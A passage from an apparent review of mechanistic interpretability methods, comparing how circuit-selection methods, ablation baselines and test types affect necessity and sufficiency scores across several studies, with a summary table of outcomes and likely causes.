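Low necessity scores can also come from the method used to select a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits selected with RelP scored far lower than those selected with EAP-IG. The difference stayed the same when activations were replaced with averages instead of zeros, so unnatural zero values probably did not cause most of it.

The agreement between zeros and averages is reassuring, but both can give the same wrong score. This happens when later layers use only the size of a component's output and not its sign. In *Through the Looking Glass*, keep tests were also much more sensitive to the baseline value than deletion tests were, so a check that covers only deletions is weak evidence that a sufficiency score is reliable.

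RelP doesn't always lead to low necessity. Yao and colleagues also used it to rank neurons, but they tested groups of increasing size and required both the sufficiency and necessity scores to reach 50%. After ranking the components, a researcher still has to decide how many to include. If she stops as soon as the set is sufficient, she may leave out substitutes for the components in it. A learned mask can also leave them out.

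### Outcomes and likely causes

The table groups the results by how well the two tests agreed. The last row compares only necessity scores.

| Study and part tested | Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: one direction in an attention head | Both tests score 71% | The head's function is concentrated, and later layers respond almost in proportion |
| *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*: six components, four pairs of prompts | Patching restores 67–100% of the difference and zeroing removes 60–83% | Most of the information passes through the chosen components |
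| The same study: six components, Anna and Mike | Patching restores 100% and zeroing removes 24% | Redundancy or self-repair |
| *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*: under 1% of the neurons | Sufficiency is 0.79–0.96 and necessity is at most 0.026 | The probe adds up more evidence than it needs, so the answer is redundant but the log-odds are not |
| Jain and colleagues: 8 directions for sufficiency, 32 for necessity | Sufficiency is 0.40–0.98 and necessity is at most 0.063 | The scores use different scales, and the role remains readable in other tokens; redundancy is possible but unproven |
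| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*: circuits from two search methods | Necessity is 0.56–0.59 for EAP-IG and 0.11–0.14 for RelP | The methods select different parts; the baseline value matters little |
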